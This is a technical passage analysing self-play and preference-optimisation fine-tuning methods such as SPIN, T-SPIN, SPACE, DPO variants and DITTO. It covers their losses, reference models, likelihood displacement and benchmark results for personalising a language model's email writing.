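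From round two on, the experiment also departed from the theory by drawing half of its negatives from the previous round's opponent. These negatives don't cancel even at the first step, so they keep pushing the model in the direction of its latest change. A model that matched the demonstrations perfectly would still move if its predecessor had not matched them.

### Whether SPIN's loss becomes constant

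Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, make the stronger claim that every policy is optimal when the samples are identical to the demonstrations. If the sample $y'$ is the same as the demonstration $y$, their log-ratios are equal under any policy, so the margin is always zero and the loss is always $\log 2\approx 0.69$. They blame this for SPIN's unstable results in later rounds.

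The algebra is correct for a pair of identical responses, but two sources with the same distribution rarely produce the same text. In the last row of the table, for example, 48% of the pairs differ in their opening.

When only the distributions match, the loss is not constant. For any two different responses $a$ and $b$, the pair that prefers $a$ is exactly as common as the pair that prefers $b$. If a policy gives one of these pairs a margin of $m$, it gives the other a margin of $-m$. Since the logistic loss is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

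$$\tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)\big]\;\ge\;-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2$$

A margin of 3, for example, gives a loss of 0.05 on one pair and 3.05 on the other, an average of 1.55. Any policy that favours some responses over others, relative to $\pi_t$, therefore has a higher loss than $\pi_t$. This is how Chen and colleagues prove their first theorem. With the logistic loss and enough data, the current model is the only optimal policy.

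The minimum is very shallow, though. Suppose training accidentally makes half of the responses seven times as likely relative to the other half. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss rises only from 0.693 to 0.696. Because the loss does very little to correct such a shift when $\beta$ is small, the claim that the loss is constant is nearly true in practice, though mathematically false.

### T-SPIN

T-SPIN (Triplet-based Self-Play Fine-Tuning), the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, makes two changes. The first is to keep a response $y_0$ to each prompt from the initial model, before any self-play, and to rank the current model's sample $y'$ above it. These added pairs still differ when $y'$ has become similar to the demonstration. The second change is to remove the reference model, by replacing the KL penalty in the opponent's objective with a reward for entropy, which measures how varied the responses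 are. The score then becomes $\alpha\log\pi_\theta$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}\Big)+w\,\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

The default values are $\alpha=1$ and $w=0.1$. In the first round, $w$ is zero because $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model.

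Wang and colleagues tested T-SPIN on Zephyr-7B, the same starting model as in the 2024 experiment, with 50,000 demonstrations from the same collection. They used a different set of ten benchmarks, so their averages can't be compared with the earlier ones.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
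| T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| T-SPIN without the added pairs | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |

SFT on all 200,000 demonstrations scored 42.01. T-SPIN passed this in its second round with a quarter of the demonstrations. Almost 90% of T-SPIN's total gain came from GSM8K and IFEval. IFEval tests whether a model follows simple, checkable instructions, such as a minimum length, and T-SPIN raised the starting model's score on it from 2.76% to 31.08%.

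The last row of the table shows T-SPIN without the added pairs. Its average is lower, so the pairs seem to help. But the average dips in round two, rises by about two points in round three and then rises slightly, so it doesn't fall in the late rounds, when fading should do the most damage. The added pairs are therefore not what prevents a late decline in this run. Another version kept the added pairs but restored the reference model. It did worse than T-SPIN in every round, which also suggests that removing the reference model matters.

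### Higher reward, lower likelihood

Wang and colleagues removed the reference model because SPIN's implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed since the last round, while generation depends on the probability itself. In nearly half of the pairs in SPIN's second round, the demonstration had a higher reward than the sample but a lower likelihood. For example, if a demonstration's log-probability rises from −400 to −390 and a sample's falls from −150 to −160, the reward favours the demonstration, but the model is still much more likely to write the sample.

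A perfect model would also show this pattern, which they treat as a fault. If samples and demonstrations came from the same distribution, the demonstration would be less likely than the sample in half of the pairs, leaving out ties. A share of about one half is therefore no evidence that SPIN has failed. The *average* log-likelihoods are more informative. In rounds two and three, the average for the demonstrations stayed below that for the samples. The averages would be equal if the distributions matched, so SPIN's samples still differed from the demonstrations. This counts against the theory that SPIN's signal had faded because the two had become alike.

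T-SPIN reverses the order of the averages, and the demonstrations stay likelier than the samples throughout. The cost is that matching the demonstrations is no longer optimal. By the same lemma as before, the pair loss is lowest when the score equals $\log(\pi_E/\pi_t)$ up to a constant. With T-SPIN's score, the optimum of the first term is

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

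SPIN's optimum has an extra factor of $\pi_t$. Without that factor, a company model that opens 3% of its emails with "Quick one" would go to 98% at $\alpha=1$, whereas SPIN at $\beta=1$ would take it to the correct 60%. If the model were already at 60%, the optimum without the factor would be 50%, because the ratio is then 1 for every response, which makes all responses equally likely at the optimum. The second term doesn't correct this, since it only compares the current model with the initial one.

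Real training starts from a fluent model and stops long before such a limit, so the benchmark gains are consistent with it. But SPIN has a theorem that training leaves a model unchanged once its distribution matches that of the demonstrations, and T-SPIN has no equivalent. T-SPIN's signal remains strong late in training partly because its objective, unlike SPIN's, is not to match that distribution.

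### SPACE

Six of the seven people behind T-SPIN also developed a different fix, *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *SPACE* drops the pairs and classifies each response separately as a demonstration or a model output. It uses noise contrastive estimation, an established way to learn a distribution by distinguishing its samples from those of a known distribution.

Suppose a pile contains equal numbers of demonstrations and samples from $\pi_t$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a response $y$ from the pile is a demonstration is

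$$\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_E(y\mid x)+\pi_t(y\mid x)}=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\Big)$$

SPACE puts the trained model in place of the unknown $\pi_E$ and uses the result as a classifier. With $\Delta_\theta$ for the log-ratio between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta_\theta(x,y)\big)+\log\sigma\big(-\Delta_\theta(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

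The general version adjusts both terms for the ratio $\mu$ of samples to demonstrations. To find the minimum, Wang and colleagues rewrite the loss as a constant plus an average KL divergence between the correct classification probabilities and the model's. This divergence is zero only if the model classifies every response with the correct probability, which requires $\pi_\theta=\pi_E$, so in theory a single round is enough.

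*SPACE* claims an advantage over SPIN because a model that already matches the demonstration distribution stays matched. SPIN's first theorem establishes the same property for SPIN, and its second implies that at $\beta=1$ the model matches after one round. *SPACE* misprints SPIN's loss as a difference between two separate loss terms, which may have obscured the similarity. The training signal also fades in SPACE. At the start of a round with equal numbers of demonstrations and samples, SPACE's gradient is half the SFT gradient, and it vanishes when the distributions match.

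In practice, the losses differ in how firmly they hold the model there. In the earlier example, where half of the responses become seven times as likely relative to the rest, SPACE's loss rises from 1.39 to 1.65, roughly a hundred times the rise in SPIN's loss at $\beta=0.1$. For small shifts the ratio is $1/\beta^2$, so the difference comes from the coefficient and not from separate classification. At $\beta=1$, SPIN would resist such shifts about as strongly as SPACE.

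Separate terms do let SPACE penalise a fall in a demonstration's log-ratio, whereas SPIN's loss doesn't change if the log-ratios of the demonstration and its sample fall by the same amount. In the first round, the demonstrations' implicit reward fell under SPIN and rose under SPACE.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
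| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |

These averages also cover ten benchmarks, but not the same ten as for T-SPIN. Generating more samples per demonstration helped only at first. On Mistral-7B, using three samples instead of one raised the first-round average from 50.18 to 51.25, but by round three both settings averaged 51.83.

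### Noise or a real decline

SPIN's scores fall only slightly after their peak. In the T-SPIN experiments on Zephyr-7B, the average drops by 0.52 points by the last round. Sampling error matters for a drop this small, because three of the ten benchmarks have only about 450 to 1,000 questions. Together, these three give the average a standard error of about 0.3 points, although testing every model on the same questions cancels part of that error.

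Differences between training runs seem to be larger still. The SPIN scores for Zephyr-7B in the two papers are identical in round three on all eight benchmarks they share, so they probably come from the same model. By round five, IFEval is at 22.88% in one paper and 11.75% in the other, and the averages over the shared benchmarks are 45.66 and 44.61. That gap of about one point is twice the decline that T-SPIN is supposed to fix. The settings may have changed between the two runs, but neither paper reports repeated runs to show the normal variation. In the T-SPIN experiments, SPIN on Mistral-7B also lost a point in round four and regained it in round five, which looks more like fluctuation than collapse.

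Finite samples could well cause fluctuations of this kind near a match. With 50,000 pairs, chance changes the balance between the two kinds of "Quick one" pair by only about 0.3 percentage points. But the model is trained on only one demonstration and one or two samples for each prompt, and it can learn to tell those particular texts apart even if their distributions are identical. RMSProp, the optimiser used in all of these experiments, makes this worse because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so the steps don't shrink when the useful part of the gradient fades and mostly noise remains.

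However, noise is unlikely to explain everything. Across both papers and both starting models, T-SPIN and SPACE improved in all 16 transitions from one round to the next, while SPIN improved in five of 16. Overshooting is a plausible cause of this consistent difference. The descriptions of these experiments don't mention the lower learning rate and higher $\beta$ that Chen and colleagues used in SPIN's late rounds. If SPIN ran at $\beta=0.1$ throughout, each round's target was far past the demonstrations, whereas SPACE has an effective coefficient of 1. Running SPIN at $\beta=1$ with several random seeds would largely settle whether overshooting is the cause.

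### With ten demonstrations

All the reported tests of these methods used at least 12,000 demonstrations, so we can only infer how the methods would behave with ten. A model can match the general distribution of a large set without copying any particular text, but it can match seven emails only by memorising them.

In that case, the loss does become exactly constant, because each sample is identical to its demonstration. DITTO stops far short of this point, and its pairs lose weight mainly because their margins grow.

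SPACE's guarantee is therefore less attractive for a handful of demonstrations. At its optimum, the model matches the demonstrations' distribution, which here means reproducing the seven emails word for word. Like SimPO, T-SPIN has no reference model, so it also encourages memorisation. SPIN replaces the reference every round, which lets the model move further towards the seven emails each time. Shaikh and colleagues found that DITTO outperformed SPIN when there were few demonstrations.

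The comparison with the initial model is the part of T-SPIN that transfers best. DITTO's intermodel pairs include the same kind of comparison, and its label is fairly likely to be correct, because a few rounds of training should at least have made the model's outputs more like the user's than they were at the start.

A fading contrast also means something different in a small run. With 50,000 demonstrations, it is a sign of success when the model's samples become hard to tell from the demonstrations. With only seven, the model may have learned the user's style, or it may be copying their sentences. Having it write a few emails for new prompts can show which has happened, but the loss on the training prompts can't. If the model sounds like the user only on the seven training prompts, more rounds will probably make the copying worse.

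## Overfitting, the reference model and falling likelihoods

When a model starts to copy the user's emails, its DPO training signal also weakens. Each of the 280 pairs in a DITTO run matches one of only seven emails with a sample from the model, so each email appears in 40 pairs. As an email becomes more likely, its implicit reward rises in all 40. In a large dataset with one negative per demonstration, memorising a response affects only one pair.

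### How memorisation uses up the pairs

The table below follows one 200-token email from the end of the warm start onward, with β = 0.05. Once training is under way, the log-ratio is assumed to be 5 for a newly sampled attempt and −40 for an attempt from the first round.

| Email's log-probability | Typical token probability | Margin over new attempt | Weight | Margin over old attempt | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
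| −200 (start) | 0.37 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −180 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 3 | 0.05 |
| −140 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 0.06 | 5 | 0.007 |
| −100 | 0.61 | 4.75 | 0.009 | 7 | 0.0009 |
| −40 | 0.82 | 7.75 | 0.0004 | 10 | 0.00005 |

At −100, even a new attempt has less than 2% of the initial weight, because the email's log-ratio accounts for nearly all of the margin. If the new attempts are near-copies of the email, their log-ratios rise too and the weight recovers, but the gradients for the email and the attempt then almost cancel.

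Memorisation during the warm start causes a different problem, because the reference model has then memorised the email too. If the email's log-probability is already −10 under the reference, its log-ratio can never exceed 10, which adds at most 0.5 to the margin. DPO can then widen the margin further only by making the model's attempts less likely. Stopping SFT early therefore also leaves DPO room to make the demonstrations more likely.

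A pair can lose its weight without any memorisation. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes "premature satisfaction", in which the weight shrinks once the preferred response has gained on the other one, even if it is still less likely. Suppose the email starts at a log-likelihood of −200 and the attempt at −150. By the time they are equally likely, the margin is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 and the weight is 0.08.

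The proposed remedy, HyPO, ignores the reference model for pairs in which it favours the dispreferred response. In the example, the weight would still be 0.5 when the two emails are equally likely. Trained on about 61,000 labelled pairs, a Llama 3 8B model reached a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 34.7% with HyPO, compared with 24.3% with DPO. In the ablations, adding a better reference model and an extra margin accounted for about half of HyPO's gain over DPO.

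HyPO would be risky with seven emails. The model's own attempts usually start out more likely than the user's emails, so HyPO would ignore the reference model in almost every pair and encourage memorisation, as SimPO does. The early loss of weight probably helps here by limiting memorisation.

### A frozen or a moving reference

DITTO's reference model stays frozen after the warm start. When Shaikh and colleagues replaced it with the current model at each iteration, the win rate on CMCC fell from 70.1% to 45.8%, the largest drop in their ablations. They suspect overfitting but did not test that explanation.

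With a frozen reference, the log-ratios measure how far the model has moved since the warm start, while with a moving reference they measure only the change since the last update. Suppose training on a pair effectively ends when the gap between its log-ratios reaches 60, a margin of 3. With a frozen reference, the gap stays near 60 for the whole run. With a moving reference, the margin returns to zero every round, so four rounds can produce a gap of 240 relative to the warm start. If a third of the gap comes from the email becoming more likely, its typical token probability rises from 0.37 to 0.41 with the frozen reference and to 0.55 with the moving one.

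Updating the reference also gives replay pairs their full weight again. Suppose the log-likelihood of an old attempt has fallen from −150 to −190. Under the updated reference its log-ratio is zero, so training pushes it down as hard as a new attempt, even though the model hardly ever writes such an email any more.

The size of the drop also suggests that margins in DITTO grow substantially, despite the small learning rate. If the margins had stayed near zero, every pair would have had a weight of about 0.5 with either reference, and the two versions would have trained almost identically. But Shaikh and colleagues probably chose their settings using the frozen reference, so a larger β or fewer steps might have reduced the damage from a moving reference.

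SPIN updates its reference model because it aims to match the distribution of the demonstrations, and a frozen reference would always keep the model slightly short of that match. Falling slightly short is a drawback with 50,000 demonstrations but an advantage with only seven. T-SPIN removes the reference for a different reason, to make the training reward agree with the likelihood.

Data size could therefore explain why the methods differ. Yuan and colleagues' tests of TR-DPO, a variant of DPO that updates the reference model during training, provide some support for this. When both methods were trained on the same 61,000 pairs, TR-DPO beat ordinary DPO in all four main settings, by 1.4 to 7.5 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval. However, those pairs came from a fixed, labelled dataset, and the benchmark measures general answer quality, not closeness to one author.

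The T-SPIN experiments don't settle the question either. Wang and colleagues compared no reference with a moving one but did not test a frozen one, and their smallest training set had 14,000 demonstrations. Data size is the most plausible explanation, but testing it properly would require running DITTO with frozen and moving references on, say, 7, 70 and 700 demonstrations.

### Regularised SPIN as a middle ground

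Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, combined the two kinds of reference. Their method, α-SPIN, penalises distance from both the previous round's model $\pi_{t-1}$ and the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. This is equivalent to using a single mixed reference:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

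At α = 1 this is SPIN's moving reference, and at α = 0 the reference is frozen. In between, each pair keeps part of the margin it gained earlier. If its log-ratios had moved $G$ apart by the end of the last round, it starts the next one with a margin of $\beta(1-\alpha)G$ instead of zero. If every round again continues until the margin reaches 3 at β = 0.05, the total gap grows as $G_{t}=60+\alpha G_{t-1}$:

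| α | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 108 | 146 | 177 | 300 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 117 | 171 | 223 | 1,200 |
| 1 (moving) | 60 | 120 | 180 | 240 | none |

Alami and colleagues report results only for α = 0.95. They trained Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, on 50,000 examples in the first round and 100,000 in each later round. When α was below 0.8, the model stayed too close to the original and its benchmark scores hardly improved. Over four rounds, using α = 0.95 is almost the same as using a moving reference. Someone with seven emails would probably need a much lower α, which would again fit the idea that the best reference depends on the amount of data.

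There is little evidence that the mixed reference helps. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, α-SPIN appeared to do better than SPIN in the humanities and STEM categories, but Alami and colleagues show this only in charts.

They also varied which past models supplied the negatives. After three rounds, the average over six benchmarks was 47.60 with negatives from the last two models and 46.69 with negatives from the latest model alone. The two settings are identical in the first round, when only the original model is available, yet their scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, already differed by 1.1 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. By the third round, the difference on GSM8K was 3.1 points, so the benefit of the older negatives may well be real.

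Sampling evenly from all past models, which game theorists call fictitious play, gave mixed but promising results. α-SPIN improved in writing and STEM but got slightly worse at reasoning. DITTO's replay comparisons are a milder version of the same idea. Replay affects which texts training makes less likely, while the reference model controls how far their likelihood falls, so replay doesn't make up for a reference that changes during training.

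### When the demonstration itself becomes less likely

The user's email can become less likely even as the margin grows. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the email's log-ratio and the attempt's, so the loss can decrease while both log-ratios fall, as long as the attempt's falls further. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even though training reduces the loss.

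Suppose emails can open in three ways, and the model distinguishes them only by informality. "Dear all" scores 0, "Hi all" scores 1 and "Yo" scores 3. The user opens with "Hi all" and the model with "Dear all", so training on this pair makes the model more informal. A shift of $s$ towards informality multiplies each opening's probability by $e^{s\times\text{score}}$, and the three results are then rescaled to sum to one.

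| Shift | "Dear all" | "Hi all" | "Yo" | Gap between log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 32% | 29% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 18% | 24% | 59% | 1 |
| 2 | 1% | 5% | 93% | 2 |

The probability of the user's opening rises slightly at first and then falls to 5%, even though the gap keeps growing and the loss keeps falling. A model that could change the first two openings separately could leave "Yo" at 10% and raise "Hi all" to 71%. The gap would again be 2, so the DPO loss would be the same.

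Razin and colleagues' theory describes the same mechanism in real models. A language model has an output vector for every token, and a token's log-probability rises with the overlap between that vector and the model's internal state. Training on a pair of single-token responses moves this state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. If the two vectors are similar, their difference may overlap little with the preferred token's vector, and the training can favor other tokens more than the preferred one.

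Razin and colleagues ran experiments with one prompt at a time and single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely. Displacement therefore doesn't require a large dataset or long responses. Razin and colleagues mention earlier theoretical work, including a 2024 paper by Ren and Sutherland, that covered simpler cases such as linear models or pairs differing in one token.

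Longer responses can also cause probability to shift to the wrong tokens. Once the model's attempt has diverged from the user's email, DPO directly lowers the probability of each remaining token in the attempt. For a single softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, this raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. Lowering the probability of "well" after "I hope this email finds you" therefore mostly raises the probability of "in good health", which the user wouldn't write either.

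To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues use a measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and the dispreferred response. Then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in those with the lowest scores. The edit distance between the texts did not predict this.

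Length has a strong effect on this score. If all the internal vectors were the same unit vector, the score would be $m_w(m_l-m_w)$, where $m_w$ and $m_l$ are the lengths in tokens of the user's email and the model's attempt. A 40-token email paired with a 150-token attempt would score 4,400, and a pair of equal length would score zero. Users who write short emails may therefore be at particular risk, because chat models tend to write longer ones.

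Displacement is harmful only if the probability moves to worse responses, as it did when Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and by a similar amount on the test prompts.

DITTO's demonstration pairs should be less vulnerable, because one response comes from a person and the other from the model. The intermodel pairs are more like those in the refusal experiment, since both responses come from similar checkpoints, but they make up only 10% of a batch. The risk may grow as training makes the model's emails more like the user's.

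Sampling new attempts each round helps correct this. If the model starts writing "Yo", the next round's negatives open with "Yo", and ranking "Hi all" above them makes the model more formal again. A run that samples all its negatives at the start lacks this correction, which may partly explain why that version of DITTO did worse. Shaikh and colleagues measured win rates in their ablations, so it is unclear how much displacement occurs in DITTO.

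### Remedies for displacement

*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihoods of both preferred and dispreferred responses fall sharply on test data, not just on the training pairs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes how DPO tends to drive both probabilities to zero, and proposes losses that resist this.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall in likelihood to outlier tokens, and adds a regularisation term that keeps the likelihood of the preferred responses similar throughout DPO training. Outliers matter for a personal model because an email's log-probability can fall by 30 when the log-probabilities of three tokens each fall by 10, and those tokens might be the user's most unusual words. Checking individual tokens as well as the total is therefore useful.

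The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Training without the term on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than adding the term did.

The right λ depends on how the software averages the SFT loss. DPO's upward pull on an email's log-probability is β times the pair's weight, or 0.025 at the start and about 0.0024 at a margin of 3. If the software averages the SFT loss over 200 tokens, λ = 1 adds a pull of 0.005, which is a fifth of DPO's initial pull but about twice its pull at a margin of 3. The SFT pull doesn't shrink as the margin grows, so with seven emails it can bring back the memorisation that early stopping avoided.

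A one-sided penalty would be safer:

$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\,-\Delta_\theta(x,y_E)\big)$$

Here $y_E$ is the user's email. The penalty applies only while the email is less likely under the trained model than under the frozen reference, so it doesn't reward further memorisation.

Filtering by CHES score is also possible with a small dataset, because one can discard some of the ten attempts per prompt and still keep all seven demonstrations. But filtering may remove the attempts closest to the user's writing, which can be the most informative negatives. Nobody appears to have tested this trade-off with so few demonstrations.

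### How many rounds to run

DITTO's win rate dipped in round two, but after round four it was 31.5% higher in relative terms than after round one. Results got worse beyond six rounds, which Shaikh and colleagues think was probably because of overfitting. The published four rounds are therefore a sensible default.

The dip in round two makes it unwise to stop at the first decline, because that would have missed the whole gain. Shaikh and colleagues suggest the dip may come from noisier early samples, although it is small enough to be chance. The averages cover ten CMCC authors, so the best stopping point for one user may be different.

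One can save the LoRA adapter after every round, have each version write emails for a few new prompts, and let the user choose among the emails without knowing which round produced them. This avoids setting emails aside for validation. Six rounds are enough for this comparison, and the user can return to an earlier adapter if a later one has started copying the demonstrations.

### What to monitor during training

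The loss and the share of correctly ordered pairs are poor warnings of memorisation and displacement, since both can look excellent while these happen. The log-probabilities, which DPO already computes, are more useful. If the reference model is updated during training, they need to be compared with those from a saved copy of the warm-started model, because each update resets the margins.

| What to check | Warning sign | Likely problem |
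|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of each demonstration | Rises towards zero | Memorisation |
| Log-probability of each demonstration | Falls below its value after the warm start | Displacement |
| Weights of pairs with new attempts | Nearly all close to zero | Saturation |
| Average log-ratio of new attempts | Keeps growing quickly from round to round | Drift from the warm-started model |
| Individual tokens in the demonstrations | A few fall sharply | Displacement through outlier tokens |
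| Emails for new prompts | Contain whole sentences from the demonstrations | Copying |
| Emails for new prompts | Exaggerate one of the user's habits | Overshooting the user's style |

The aim is to write new emails in the user's voice, not to reproduce the old ones, so a fall in their log-probability alone is not a reason to stop. If the new emails still sound right, the displacement is probably harmless. If they have become stranger or more extreme, the previous round's adapter is the better choice, and a one-sided penalty is worth trying before the next run.

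## What has been measured with a handful of demonstrations

The DITTO win rates quoted so far all come from one benchmark, which Shaikh and colleagues built from texts by 20 authors. Ten are students whose writing is in CMCC, and ten are journalists whose news articles are in CCAT, part of the Reuters archive. Each author has seven texts for training, two or three for validation, and two or three for testing.

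Shaikh and colleagues used each of DITTO, SFT and SPIN to train a separate copy of Mistral 7B Instruct for every author. They compared these with prompting Mistral and the much larger GPT-4, either with all seven training texts in the prompt (few-shot) or with the task alone (zero-shot). For each test prompt, GPT-4 judged which of two outputs was closer to the author's real text. It was shown every pair in both orders because language models often favour one position.

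| Method | Model | CMCC | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 71.67% | 82.50% |
| SFT | Mistral 7B | 56.78% | 73.89% |
| SPIN | Mistral 7B | 51.56% | 62.13% |
| Few-shot | Mistral 7B | 46.89% | 40.37% |
| Zero-shot | Mistral 7B | 27.33% | 18.06% |
| Few-shot | GPT-4 | 63.89% | 53.70% |
| Zero-shot | GPT-4 | 31.89% | 19.35% |

DITTO leads SFT by 14.9 points on CMCC and 8.6 on CCAT, and it leads few-shot GPT-4 by 7.8 points on CMCC and 28.8 on CCAT. All of its leads are statistically significant except the one over few-shot GPT-4 on CMCC. The paper's text gives DITTO's average lead over SPIN as 20.2 points in one place and 9.3 in another, and this table supports 20.2.

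Each figure is an average over six opponents, so it depends partly on how weak they are, and the two zero-shot methods are easy to beat. Even if DITTO won every comparison with those two, it must have won at least 57.5% of its comparisons with the other four methods on CMCC, and 73.8% on CCAT, to reach these averages.

Results also vary widely between authors. On CMCC, SFT's win rate ranges from 18% for one author to 86% for another, while DITTO's stays between 58% and 82%. Two authors for whom SFT did very badly account for more than half of DITTO's average lead over SFT, but DITTO still did better than SFT for 18 of the 20 authors and tied for one. DITTO had the highest win rate of the seven methods for nine of the ten journalists but only five of the ten students, including a tie.

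The Mistral rows are the fairest test of whether training is worthwhile, because they all use the same model and the same seven texts. SFT beat few-shot prompting by 10 points on CMCC and 34 on CCAT, and DITTO improved on SFT.

### Sixteen people judging their own emails

GPT-4 tends to favour text that sounds like a language model, so Shaikh and colleagues also had people judge the emails. They recruited 16 participants on Twitter, who each chose four email-writing tasks. Participants wrote two demonstrations for each of two tasks. For the other two tasks, they compared emails from five methods, without knowing which method had produced which email, and chose the one they preferred. One method was a GPT-4 prompt that the participants had written and revised themselves.

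The five methods form ten pairs, and each of the 16 people compared every pair on their two test tasks, making 320 choices in total. Each method appeared in 128 of them.

| Method | Win rate | Choices won |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% | 88 |
| SFT | 55.5% | 71 |
| Few-shot GPT-4 | 51.6% | 66 |
| Participant's own prompt, GPT-4 | 46.9% | 60 |
| Zero-shot GPT-4 | 27.3% | 35 |

DITTO leads SFT by 13.3 points, few-shot prompting by 17.2 and the participants' own prompts by 21.9. The paper's introduction gives 12, 23.9 and 27.9 for the same comparisons. Every lead is significant in the published test. Of the 128 choices involving DITTO, 32 were against zero-shot GPT-4. Even if it won all of these, it won at least 56 of the 96 choices against the three stronger methods, or 58%.

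The user study is better evidence than the benchmark for someone who wants help with emails, because the people who wrote the demonstrations also judged the results. But the study was small. Each method produced only 32 emails, and eight choices by one person are less informative than eight by different people. Many participants were PhD students who knew how to prompt a language model. Their prompts were probably better than most people's, which makes DITTO's win over those prompts more impressive, but their taste in emails may not be typical.

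The participants also chose the email they *preferred*, which may not have been the one that sounded most like them, since an email could win on quality alone. A comparison of word frequencies suggests that style played a part. Few-shot GPT-4 used words such as "greatly", "appreciate" and "message" significantly more often than DITTO, mostly in stock phrases, even though its prompt included the participants' four emails.

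### Four demonstrations against 500 labelled pairs

The test with one annotator's four demonstrations and 500 labelled pairs is the only direct comparison of demonstrations and pairwise preferences. Pairs from the untouched model may not have helped because neither output in a pair was much like the annotator's writing. One demonstration invites the annotator's lab to an "EYE SCREAM" social, and another ends with "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone".

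A chat model rarely writes like this unprompted. If it does so once in 1,000 samples, then on average only one of the 500 pairs, which contain 1,000 samples in total, includes an email in the right style. The other 499 may teach the model to write shorter or friendlier announcements but contain almost no information about the annotator's jokes. Shaikh and colleagues describe the samples as out of distribution relative to the demonstrations.

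SFT on the four demonstrations makes such emails far more common among the samples, so the labels become more informative. The estimate that matching DITTO takes more than 500 such pairs is very rough, because each win rate came from only 20 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 11 points for win rates near 50%.

According to the paper's introduction, demonstrations are an order of magnitude more sample-efficient than preference pairs. By count, the ratio is above 100 (500 choices to four emails), but writing an email takes longer than choosing from a pair. If a choice takes 20 seconds and an email takes five minutes, 500 choices take almost three hours and four emails take 20 minutes. Demonstrations would then take about an eighth of the time, for one person and one kind of email.

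### How many demonstrations, how similar, and which starting model

Shaikh and colleagues also trained DITTO on one to seven demonstrations per CMCC author. The relative gain in win rate over a single demonstration was 5% with two, 11.9% with three and 15.4% with seven. This gain roughly doubles with each of the first few demonstrations, although Shaikh and colleagues write that performance itself does.

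These relative gains imply that one demonstration already provides much of the benefit. If seven give a win rate of 70%, one gives about 61%. A single email shows roughly how long the user's emails are, how formal they are and whether they open with a greeting, but it can't show which of its features are habits. The second and third emails probably help with that. Someone who finds writing seven demonstrations tedious can stop at three or four without losing much, at least on this measure.

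DITTO may help more when the demonstrations resemble one another. Shaikh and colleagues asked a language model to rate the cohesiveness of each author's set from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with DITTO's improvement over few-shot prompting. If the correlation covers all 20 authors, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.73, so the result is suggestive at best.

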